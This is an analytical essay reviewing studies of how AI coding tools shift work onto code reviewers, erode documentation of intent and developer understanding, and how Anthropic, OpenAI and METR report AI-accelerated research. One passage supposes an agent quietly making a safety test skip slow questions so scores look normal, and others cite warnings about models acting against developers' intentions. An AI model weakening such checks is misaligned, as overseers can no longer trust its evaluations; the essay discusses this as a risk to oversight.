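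A team that keeps up its review coverage can still have a problem if a few experienced people do all the additional work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem in Microsoft-owned open-source projects, using the limited preview of GitHub Copilot that began in June 2021. The preview officially supported only five languages, including Python and JavaScript, so the study compared 1,660 projects written mainly in supported languages with 1,095 projects in others, such as Java and C++, over the year before and the year after the preview began.

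In the supported languages, projects received about 4% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also had to add 2.4% more revisions after submitting them. Xu and colleagues interpret this small increase as a sign of lower-quality code arriving for review, but it could also mean that reviewers had become more demanding.

The effects on individuals were larger. Contributors in the least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. The most active quarter ("core contributors") made 19% fewer commits and reviewed 6.5% more pull requests. Review grew at least as fast as pull requests, so these projects roughly kept pace, but they relied on their most experienced people to do it.

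Xu and colleagues argue that core contributors wrote less code because they had more to review. In their illustration, the average core contributor does about 10 more reviews a year and makes 164 fewer commits. Reviewing would account for the entire drop only if each additional review took as much time as 16 commits, which is hard to believe. Core contributors may also have been doing work that the researchers didn't measure, such as answering newcomers' questions, or they may have been writing less code for reasons unrelated to Copilot.

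The result also seems to conflict with Hoffmann and colleagues, who found that maintainers did less reviewing after getting free access to Copilot. Both findings can be right, because a coding assistant gives someone a reason to write more and review less, but if everyone else has one too, more work arrives for that person to review. Xu and colleagues measured the combined effect on a project's experienced members, without knowing who used Copilot.

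The Copilot of 2021 could do little more than complete the code a person was typing, so the size of these effects is weak evidence about agents. The division of labor is still relevant, because an agent makes it easier for someone who barely knows a project to submit a plausible change, but someone who knows the project well still has to judge whether the change belongs there.

### What developers report about their own review time

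Some of the claims about AI shifting effort to reviewers come from a single survey, reported in *The Fast and Spurious*. Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026) recruited 415 software practitioners through 56 open-source communities and asked how AI had changed different parts of their work. Newman and colleagues cite the survey for the finding that AI adoption redistributed developers' effort rather than raising their productivity.

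Among frequent AI users, 84.3% said that AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. This group includes both people who spent more time on review and people who saw no change. Only 25.1% of frequent users said that they now took part in more reviews, compared with 9.8% of less frequent users. For many of the other frequent users, review had probably changed little.

The survey is still evidence against the idea that saved time mostly goes into review. Nearly three-quarters of frequent users said they were changing more lines of code a day, about three times the share who said they were doing more reviews.

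Afroz and colleagues conclude that much of the productivity gain may be "spurious", because effort saved in one place is spent in another. Their data don't fully support this. They asked people for their impressions at one point in time, so they can't show that AI caused the redistribution, or that the hours added to review cancel out the hours saved on writing. One participant said that projects now took more of their time, but still far less than making everything by hand would have. The survey also dates from 2025 or earlier, when fewer reviewers handled changes that an agent had made from start to finish.

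### How people review AI-written code

The amount of time reviewers have matters less if they spend it on the right things. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, asking them the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI. Most had experience of both, and almost half had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests.

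Respondents ranked eight activities by time spent on each when reviewing a change that was a candidate for merging. A rank of 1 means the most time and 8 the least, so a negative change in the table means the activity moved up the list for AI-written code.

| Activity | Average rank, human-written | Average rank, AI-written | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the code or exploring how it behaves | 5.98 | 4.91 | −1.08 |
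| Checking that tests cover risky behavior | 3.87 | 3.38 | −0.49 |
| Inspecting the surrounding code | 3.86 | 3.42 | −0.44 |
| Coordinating with others | 6.12 | 5.74 | −0.38 |
| Reasoning about complicated logic | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.00 |
| Weighing design and maintainability | 4.75 | 5.30 | +0.55 |
| Writing feedback | 5.25 | 6.06 | +0.81 |
| Understanding the intent from the description | 2.98 | 4.01 | +1.03 |

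Reviewers of AI-written code spend a larger share of their effort finding out what the program does, and a smaller share on the author's explanation and the design. This makes sense if they don't trust the explanation. If a colleague writes that a change is safe because nothing else uses a certain function, the reviewer can usually assume the colleague checked, but may want to check the same claim themselves when it comes from an agent.

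Respondents also applied different standards for approval when AI wrote the code. Asked what most often convinces them that they have checked enough, 41% chose tests that cover the risky behavior for human-written code, but only 24% did for AI-written code. The share who relied on their own reasoning through the critical cases was 29% for human-written code and 55% for AI-written code. If part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 19% would block a human-written change until someone settled the question, and 44% would block an AI-written one.

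Ranks can't show whether total review time went up. An activity that drops from third to fourth place may still take longer than before if other activities have grown more. The results do suggest that reviewing AI-written code properly takes a lot of time, because running a program and reasoning through its critical cases is slower than reading a description and trusting the tests.

These survey answers are hard to reconcile with the data from the company where unreviewed changes increased ninefold. If 44% of reviewers there blocked AI-written changes whenever they couldn't verify something, AI-written pull requests should have gone through many more rounds of revision, but He and colleagues found no increase in rounds and only slightly more comments. Some of the additional checking would not appear in the logs, such as a reviewer running the program on their own machine. But the survey asked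 people how they typically handle a single change, and a reviewer with 15 more waiting and a manager who counts merged pull requests may not check each one as carefully as they described. Rahman and colleagues also recruited mainly from open-source projects, where maintainers can reject a change without missing a company target.

Findings on design also seem to conflict. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave design lower priority in AI-written changes. But the first finding compares reviewing now with reviewing in the past, and the second compares AI-written code with human-written code today. Newman and colleagues' developers also had AI reviewers to handle many of the small problems. Reviewers without that help may have to spend their time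 checking that the code works.

### Longer reviews can mean longer waits

Several sources report that reviews now take longer, though longer reviews don't necessarily mean more scrutiny. According to Faros' *AI is making engineers faster. So why does everything feel slower?*, the median time a pull request spends in review is 441.5% higher with high AI use, or about 5.4 times as long. Osmani attributes the increase to the difficulty of working out why an agent made a change when nobody has written down the reasons.

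That difficulty is real, but it can't explain most of such a large increase. If each change took 5.4 times as much attention, a developer who used to review for 5 hours a week would need 27 hours for the same number of changes, and teams with high AI use also have more changes to review. Most of the additional time is far more likely to be spent waiting.

The software that records review times measures how long a pull request stays open rather than how long anyone looks at it. For example, a reviewer might read a change for ten minutes on Monday morning and ask a question. The author is supervising three agents on other tasks and doesn't reply until Wednesday. If the reviewer spends five minutes reading the answer on Thursday morning and then approves the change, the software records a three-day review, although the reviewer spent only 15 minutes on it.

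The other figures from Faros fit this explanation. The median wait before anyone starts reviewing a change rose by 157%, and tasks spent 82% longer blocked or in a queue. Faros also reports a 31% increase in pull requests merged without any review, the opposite of what we would expect if teams had become more careful. If that figure refers to the share of pull requests, a team that used to merge 10% of its changes unreviewed would now merge about 13% that way, a much smaller shift than at He and colleagues' company. If it refers to the number, the share may not have risen at all, because teams were merging more changes overall.

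Chen and Stratton's finding that reviews took longer after companies adopted agents is open to the same two readings. So is He and colleagues' finding that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a decision than other pull requests of similar size. The researchers suggest that reviewers were more engaged, and the 9% increase in comments partly supports this. But the measured time also includes time spent waiting for authors to reply, and authors who use agents heavily may reply more slowly because they have more other work.

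Shorter times can be just as misleading, because they can make it look as if a company has cleared its backlog. At He and colleagues' company, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took at least 66 hours from first commit to merge when delays were at their worst in 2025. That threshold fell in early 2026, mainly because a much smaller share of changes got a substantive human review. For the changes that did, the threshold had risen from about 63 hours to 114, and it was still around 73 in 2026.

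## Whether documentation, design discussion and understanding shrink

A team that reviews each change less closely can still oversee its software if it keeps good records, discusses designs before building them, and understands how the system works. All of this takes time and none of it shows up in a count of merged pull requests, so teams could do less of it as their output grows, though records, discussion and understanding needn't all change in the same direction.

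Storey distinguishes technical debt, which is messy code that makes later changes harder, from intent debt, the loss of the reasons behind the code, and cognitive debt, the loss of shared understanding. AI may reduce technical debt, since agents can tidy code and write tests, while the other two grow. Intent debt and cognitive debt also worsen each other. A newcomer can't form an accurate picture of a system if nobody recorded its purpose, and a developer who doesn't understand a decision can't write down the reason for it.

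Storey's article offers an argument rather than measurements, and its main example is the stalled student team. Most of the workplace evidence comes from the study by Newman and colleagues.

### What reviewers at one company remember

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each, choosing most of them because they had the heaviest review loads in two large collections of code. They then emailed a survey based on the interview themes to 28,130 people at the company. About 9% gave usable answers, and 6% finished the survey.

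Only people who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding answered the questions about what had changed, and they answered from memory. Each saw only some of the questions, so every figure in the table comes from roughly 240 to 320 people. Sampling error alone could move a figure by about 6 percentage points.

| Since AI-assisted coding | Agree, or more often | Disagree, or less often | Clear shift? |
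|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions lack context the reviewer needs | 20% | 47% | Yes, less often |
| The author's reasoning is missing | 31% | 33% | No |
| Reviewers spend extra time on poorly explained changes | 42% | 25% | Yes, more often |
| Authors discuss design with reviewers less in advance | 44% | 20% | Yes |
| Reviewers put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem | 56% | 15% | Yes |
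| The author can't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% | Yes, more often |
| Reviews feel less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% | Yes |
| Review is less valuable for keeping up with the codebase | 43% | 38% | No |

Because so few people replied, those who were unhappy about review could be overrepresented. But the respondents also reported improvements, which makes their complaints more credible. Besides the better descriptions, they said that authors left review comments unaddressed less often, and that they saw the same mistakes across pull requests less often.

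### Fuller descriptions, but not more reasons

Descriptions of pull requests at this company seem to have improved, which suggests that AI isn't simply shrinking documentation. They probably improved because AI can write a description in seconds and some developers used to write hardly anything. One interviewee suggested that more pull requests now have descriptions.

Other interviewees complained that AI-written descriptions often leave out why the author made the change. The survey results fit this complaint fairly well, because missing reasoning was about as common as before, and reviewers more often spent extra time on poorly explained changes.

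In the earlier payment example, an agent that removes the two-second pause can write a good description, saying that the change deletes a delay, speeds up checkout and passes every test. This tells a reviewer more than a human colleague's description that just reads "speed up checkout". But neither description explains why the pause was there, because neither the agent nor the colleague had that information.

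Teams are also writing down what experienced staff used to keep in their heads. When Newman and colleagues asked developers about ways to ease the load of review, 40% said they had improved this kind of documentation or seen colleagues do so, and respondents rated it among the most helpful remedies. They often did this because agents make mistakes when they lack a team's unwritten knowledge. One interviewee looked forward to agents having the team's "tribal knowledge" when they write and review code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI kept its design documents in the project's files for the same reason.

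Documentation written for agents may not serve people equally well. For example, an instruction file might tell agents never to retry a charge within two seconds. Agents would then keep the delay, but an engineer who later replaced the billing service couldn't tell whether the rule still mattered. Another interviewee found that agents sometimes followed written decisions more strictly than the team had intended, which created friction. Storey recommends recording the reason for each decision, which would help with both problems.

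### Design discussion after the code exists

Most of the surveyed developers said their reviewing had shifted toward design and intent. Yet more than twice as many agreed as disagreed that code authors now discuss design with them less in advance. Both can be true if people increasingly discuss a design after the code exists. Interviewees said authors feel less need to talk about a design beforehand because they can use AI to prototype it quickly and see how it works. One engineering manager's team puts the design document and the code in the same pull request, and the manager tells the team to care more about the document.

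We can't tell from the survey whether people discuss design less overall. Reviewers could be spending less time on design even though their reviewing has shifted toward it. Suppose a reviewer used to spend an hour on each change, with 20 minutes on design and 40 on small mistakes. An AI reviewer now catches the small mistakes, and a longer queue leaves the human reviewer 20 minutes per change, including 15 for design. The reviewer can truthfully report a shift toward design, although each change gets five minutes less design review than before.

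Discussing a design late may also do less harm than it used to. The usual argument for discussing it first is that a paragraph is easier to change than a program. If an agent can rebuild the program in an hour, much of that advantage disappears, and colleagues may learn more from three working prototypes than from a document describing them.

This is a good argument for choices that are easy to reverse, such as the layout of a settings page. It is weaker when the software has already collected data, or when other teams have started to rely on it. Authors also become less open to criticism once they have something that works. One interviewee said that people in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". A reviewer who thinks the team shouldn't build the feature has to say so to an author who believes it is finished.

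### Authors who can't explain their changes

Nearly half of respondents said authors were more often unable to explain or justify their changes than before, and 24% of the reviewers surveyed encountered this at least half the time. One interviewee described asking authors why they hadn't done something differently and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that".

Storey uses the term cognitive surrender for accepting an AI's output with hardly any scrutiny. An example would be a developer pasting in an agent's redesign of the login system because the tests pass. Cognitive offloading is different, because the person hands a tool a well-defined job, such as checking spelling, and keeps thinking about the rest. A developer who has an agent write a tedious conversion function, and knows what it should return, is offloading.

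When an author surrenders to an agent, it changes what a review can achieve. An interviewee who had tried to coach an author's agent through review comments said the reviewer ended up with more responsibility and the author with none. Another felt like a "pass through" to language models rather than someone training engineers. That would explain why so many respondents saw less opportunity for mentoring. Half also said review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, while 28% disagreed.

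Respondents were evenly split on whether review had become less valuable for keeping up with the codebase. The question did not measure whether they understood the system as well as before. A developer who no longer writes much code might find review more valuable than ever, because it is the only way they still learn what colleagues are building. One interviewee said people no longer had time to read the code and learn from it because so many pull requests were arriving.

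AI might give reviewers that time back, or help them understand more in the time they have. In the survey, 79% of those asked about their own use of AI in reviewing said they used it to understand pull requests. But people who used AI for reviewing found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, probably because those with the longest queues were most likely to try it. Nearly everyone at the company had some experience of AI review, so the survey can't show how they would have coped without it.

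The survey also provides little evidence about newcomers, who may be losing the most, because only 8% of respondents had started reviewing after AI-written code arrived. Newcomers depend on mentoring and on reading other people's changes, while senior developers can draw on years of earlier knowledge.

### What people know about code they made with AI

Several experiments have tested understanding directly. In *More Code, Less Understanding?* (Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 2026), 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they wanted and one with none. After each task, a language model wrote questions about the code the participant had just written, such as where it performs a certain check or why they chose a certain approach. The researchers removed poor questions and graded the answers by hand.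 Participants could look at their code while answering but couldn't use AI.

The median score for completing the task was 84 out of 100 with AI and 35 without it. The median share of questions answered correctly was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points (odds ratio 0.58, 95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.91).

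That is a modest loss for more than twice as much finished work, though the test may understate it. Many people who worked without AI got every question right, so the test couldn't measure how much more they knew. The loss was largest on a task where AI helped a great deal, writing a set of tests from scratch. Students who used AI answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 93% for those who didn't, but only 12 students did that task. The estimated effect among professionals and researchers alone was about the same as for the whole group, but there were too few of them to rule out no effect.

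*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at programmers learning an unfamiliar library. The 52 participants used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Anthropic describes them as mostly junior, although more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for two short tasks with Trio. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

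The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). That gap of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.74) is large for a session of about an hour. It was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill most relevant to checking an agent's work. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

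Results varied a great deal with how people used the assistant.

| Use of AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
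| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

In the table, the two people who had AI write the code and then asked about it took 4.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything, and scored more than twice as high. This suggests that AI doesn't have to reduce understanding if people spend some of the saved time learning how the code works. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious people may have scored better whichever approach they used.

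People may not spend the time that way unless they have a reason to. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and professional developers write one short program by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then gave the participants an unannounced test, asking them to find errors planted in both programs and in a third they had never seen.

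| | Written by hand | Written with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved participants about ten minutes of writing code. After using it, they took half a minute longer to look for errors and missed about one more error for every three participants. They still knew the AI-assisted code far better than code written by a stranger. On tasks this small, they could probably have made up the difference by rereading the code for a few minutes.

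Oertel and colleagues watched screen recordings to see whether participants put the time saved by AI into checking, and found no obvious difference. About as many participants ran the program and its tests before handing it in with AI as without it. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially. Participants in an experiment have little reason to study a program they will never use again, and developers with a target for merged pull requests may not have much more reason to.

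Two experiments found no clear loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), Copilot helped people complete tasks in existing code. It didn't improve their understanding of the code, but there was no sign that understanding got worse. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored only 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-person experiment that found no major difference in comprehension. Both experiments were too small to rule out a modest loss.

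Any loss of understanding may not keep growing after the work is done. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, 2026) compared computer science students who coded with and without ChatGPT. Those who used it got better marks for their code but remembered less about it straight afterwards. Over the next 48 hours, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much more they forgot.

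Most of these participants used a chatbot or an assistant like Copilot, so they usually had to ask for code piece by piece and fit it together. An agent does that work for the user. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more, because people no longer have to think through what to ask.

### Whether other developers can take over the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence against a serious problem. It reports a two-stage experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, new participants were randomly assigned one of these versions and developed it further without AI.

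AI cut the median time for the first stage by 30.7%. The second group took about as long whether or not the first developer had used AI, and the quality of their code didn't differ significantly, which suggests that AI hadn't made the code much harder to work with.

This is strong evidence against the idea that code written with an AI assistant is unusually hard to follow. It has less bearing on cognitive debt, because nobody in the second stage had written the code they received, so the experiment couldn't detect a difference in what the original developers knew. In a real team, the person who takes over can often ask the original developer about the code, and any loss of understanding would appear then. Borg and colleagues name cognitive debt as a risk for future studies to examine.

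Borg and colleagues also tested only one added feature, in late 2024, before most developers used agents. Small problems can build up over hundreds of changes. They cite a study of 806 GitHub projects in which the code became substantially more complex and automated checks raised more warnings after the projects adopted Cursor. So the code itself may deteriorate too, though evidently not within a single feature.

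### Good text without understanding

The results from Newman and colleagues suggest that written explanations can improve while developers' understanding gets worse. A plausible reason is that an agent can now write the description as well as the code, and the developer may have read neither carefully. Before AI, a developer had to understand a change at least roughly to describe it well, so a good description was some evidence of understanding. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can give a team the appearance of understanding and make cognitive debt harder to detect.

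The survey alone doesn't establish this. Reviewers gave general impressions of many pull requests, so the ones with better descriptions may not be the ones whose authors couldn't explain them. Authors may also struggle to explain their changes because they now submit so many. Someone who merges eight pull requests in a week may forget the details of the first, even if they wrote every line by hand.

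*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) comes closer to a direct test, because it measured both what participants produced and how well they understood it. 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent produced longer code with more comments, but they correctly identified their own code 59% of the time, compared with 96% for chatbot users. They also scored 63% on questions about what parts of the code were for, compared with 86% for chatbot users.

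Some of this gap may exist because agent users got more done and had more code to remember. Comments inside code also differ from a description written for a reviewer. Still, the gaps are large, and the comments evidently didn't prevent them. Among students, well-commented code clearly didn't prove that its author understood it, though I think it would be too strong to conclude the same about professional teams.

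Programmers seem to have some idea of how well they understand their code. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, people's ratings of their understanding matched their results. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their understanding higher also found errors faster, although 18 of 33 rated their understanding of AI-assisted and handwritten code the same. A reviewer might therefore learn more by asking the programmer how well they understand a change than by reading a polished description of it.

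Some reviewers already seem to give less weight to the description of a change. The practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues gave it lower priority when AI had written the code. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees used to read changes from reliable colleagues less rigorously, but now reviews every change as closely as an intern's. This is sensible, but it makes reviewing those colleagues' changes take longer.

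### What each loss would do to oversight

Without a record of why the existing code was written, a reviewer can't tell whether a change undoes an earlier decision that still matters. Any resulting fault may surface only much later, when investigators will find a clear account of what the agent did but no explanation of why the original code was there.

When developers stop discussing designs in advance, fewer people get a say. The privacy engineer in the earlier example might read the design of the location feature, but is much less likely to see the pull request that implements it. The reviewer who does see it may know the code well but have little knowledge of privacy law. Discussing the design later with the same people would do less harm than leaving some of them out.

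When developers understand less of the code, it is harder for them to notice that something is wrong. Review normally involves two people who have thought about a change. If the author hasn't thought about it and passes the reviewer's questions to an agent, the reviewer gets fluent answers that nobody has checked. The reviewer is then the only person overseeing the change, and usually has less time for it than the author.

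Records and understanding can partly replace each other. A team that has forgotten how its payment system works can relearn it from good decision records, and an engineer who remembers the decisions can write down what the records lack. Storey argues that without those records, a team can't repair its cognitive debt. The improvement in descriptions doesn't make up for the flat result on missing reasoning, because an agent can describe the code again at any time but can't recover a reason that nobody recorded.

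People may also need less understanding than they used to. Tavantzis and colleagues argue that a team needs only the understanding its work requires. Cognitive debt could therefore shrink if agents took over more of the work. Martin-Lopez and colleagues similarly suggest that developers may manage without detailed knowledge of the code if agents do the debugging and maintenance. That seems reasonable for details such as which line performs a check. It is less convincing for the code's purpose, which people need to know to decide whether an agent's change is a good idea. The students who used agents did worse on questions about purpose too.

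## What AI companies report about their own work

Losing track of how software works may do the most harm when the software trains or tests AI. Anthropic and OpenAI use their current models to help build the next ones. This work can include the code that checks whether a new model is safe. Suppose an agent speeds up a safety test by skipping any question the new model takes too long to answer. The test still runs and the scores look normal, but the model might have misbehaved on the skipped questions. If nobody reads the code change carefully, the company could release the model and then use it to write the next set of tests.

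In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark discuss recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and develops its own successor. They warn that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that this could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. They write that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but Clark considers it the likely next step, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

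### Anthropic's staff in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. For almost every type of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing much more with Claude's help. This roughly fits the view that saved time goes into more output.

Staff estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of this assisted work would not have happened without it. By these estimates, about a sixth of all their work was additional. Some of it was tests, documentation and tidier code, which also help oversight.

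Some people differed from the average and spent much more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. One estimated that more than 70% of their job had become reviewing and revising code. These people spent more time checking, though not necessarily by choice.

Several interviewees worried about losing the skills they needed to supervise Claude. One pointed out that an engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand learns how the system works by reading a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and learns less when Claude goes straight to the problem. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience would have recognized as a problem. Other staff were less concerned, and some occasionally worked without Claude to practice.

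Anthropic also compared its own records of Claude Code sessions from February and August 2025. The average number of messages a person sent per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, even though the tasks became harder. Anthropic takes this to mean that Claude needed less oversight, but the records can't show whether people gave as much input as the work needed.

The survey answers weren't anonymous, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. The study also predates most of the growth in what agents can do. At the time, more than half of respondents said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

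### Eight times as much code

By spring 2026, Anthropic was delegating far more. Its figures from that period range from counts of code to staff opinion.

| What Anthropic reports | Basis |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code | Count of lines, with gaps in the records of who wrote what |
| The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024 | Count of lines |
| Research staff produced about 4 times as much as they would have without AI | Median estimate in a poll of 130 employees |
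| Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks | Another Claude's judgment of each session |
| Claude's code is about as good as code written by people | The view of many staff, but not all |
| AI review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai | Test on past changes |

Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But even lines that add little take time to review. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 40 hours to review eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic acknowledges that human code review has become "a new bottleneck", but doesn't say in the article what share of changes a person still reads.

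Unlike Anthropic's account of its Code Review product, the test on past bugs gives a rough idea of what the AI reviewer misses. The reviewer would have missed about two-thirds of the bugs that later caused incidents. These bugs were probably harder than average to find, since they had got past the checks in place at the time. But the test left out bugs that human reviewers caught and the AI would have missed, so it is weak evidence for dropping human review.

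Part of Anthropic's evidence that Claude's code works is that staff correct it less often. Anthropic counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. The success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, and much of that is probably real improvement. But people who have stopped reading closely would also make fewer corrections, so the success rate would also rise if supervision got worse.

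In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut a type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the project estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Nobody would have spent four years on this, so any time spent checking the fixes was extra work. At ten minutes per fix, reading them all would take more than three working weeks. The drop in errors is strong evidence that the fixes worked, but they may still have had side effects.

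An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". One remark can't show that the problem is common, but it is a good description of cognitive debt.

### From more code to more research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July 2026 to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were getting done, given that they merged eight times as much code. His simplest model is:

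research output = (code)^β × (everything else)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI would then help as much as making every researcher 2.8 times as fast at all their work.

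This model assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Kwa also tried other values, letting researchers move their time to wherever it was most useful. The table applies his results to someone who used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week coding.

| Elasticity | Speedup per hour of coding | Hours coding with AI | Hours on everything else | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
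| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 7 | 33 | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 20 | 20 | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 33 | 7 | 2.91 times |

An eightfold increase in code is consistent with researchers spending far less time on coding than before, or far more, and the estimate of research output is nearly the same in either case. We therefore can't tell from counts of code where the saved time went. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by measuring how its staff divide their time. Anthropic would have to measure review separately, since Kwa seems to count code review as coding.

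Kwa thinks elasticities well below 0.5 are implausible. At 0.3, staff would have to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software developers, although for different inputs. Their estimate would be easier to reconcile with Kwa's view if much of Anthropic's additional code were worth little, because Kwa assumes that researchers write only as much code as is useful.

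Kwa considers the possibility that AI uses more lines of code to do the same job. METR's 2025 developer trial suggested a factor of about 1.8, with wide uncertainty, which would reduce the real increase in code to about 4.4 times. After also allowing for AI speeding up unimportant code the most, he estimates an increase in research output of 1.8 to 2.1 times. People also write code that is barely useful, and his examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. For oversight, that could be time well spent, because someone checked a result they might otherwise have taken on trust.

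Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that a doubling is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. In Kwa's simplest model, research output would then grow by a factor of only 1.6. Reviewers would still have eight times as many lines to read, so each unit of research output would require about five times as much reading.

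### What METR could check

METR staff later spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of 1.9 times falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models.

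METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is a little surprising if human review is slowing Anthropic's engineers down. Anthropic may be finding ways to review more, or the work may be going ahead with less human review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but outsiders can't examine the redacted evidence and have to trust METR's judgment on it.

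In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version included details the public one left out. It put the central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

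### What OpenAI's agents do unaided

OpenAI published *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. According to The Rundown AI's account of the second report, agents completed 46% without human intervention of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers were also delegating different kinds of tasks by then, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

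How often AI agents succeed depends heavily on the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. They do best at monitoring training, so AI has already taken over some of the checking as well as the writing. A researcher will usually notice when an agent fails to produce working code, but it is harder to notice when an agent monitoring a training run misses a problem.

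People also have little time to check each agent's work. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day checking their work would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent running time. In mid-August, when OpenAI reported 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday, the equivalent was about 19 minutes. Running time is a rough guide to how much needs checking, since agents can spend hours on attempts that nobody uses.

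Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Nobody can read 50 times as much, so researchers must be reading selectively, relying on summaries or having other agents check the work.

### Where OpenAI's staff time has gone

Some of the time saved by AI agents goes into steering them. OpenAI reports that over six months in 2026, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The company also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

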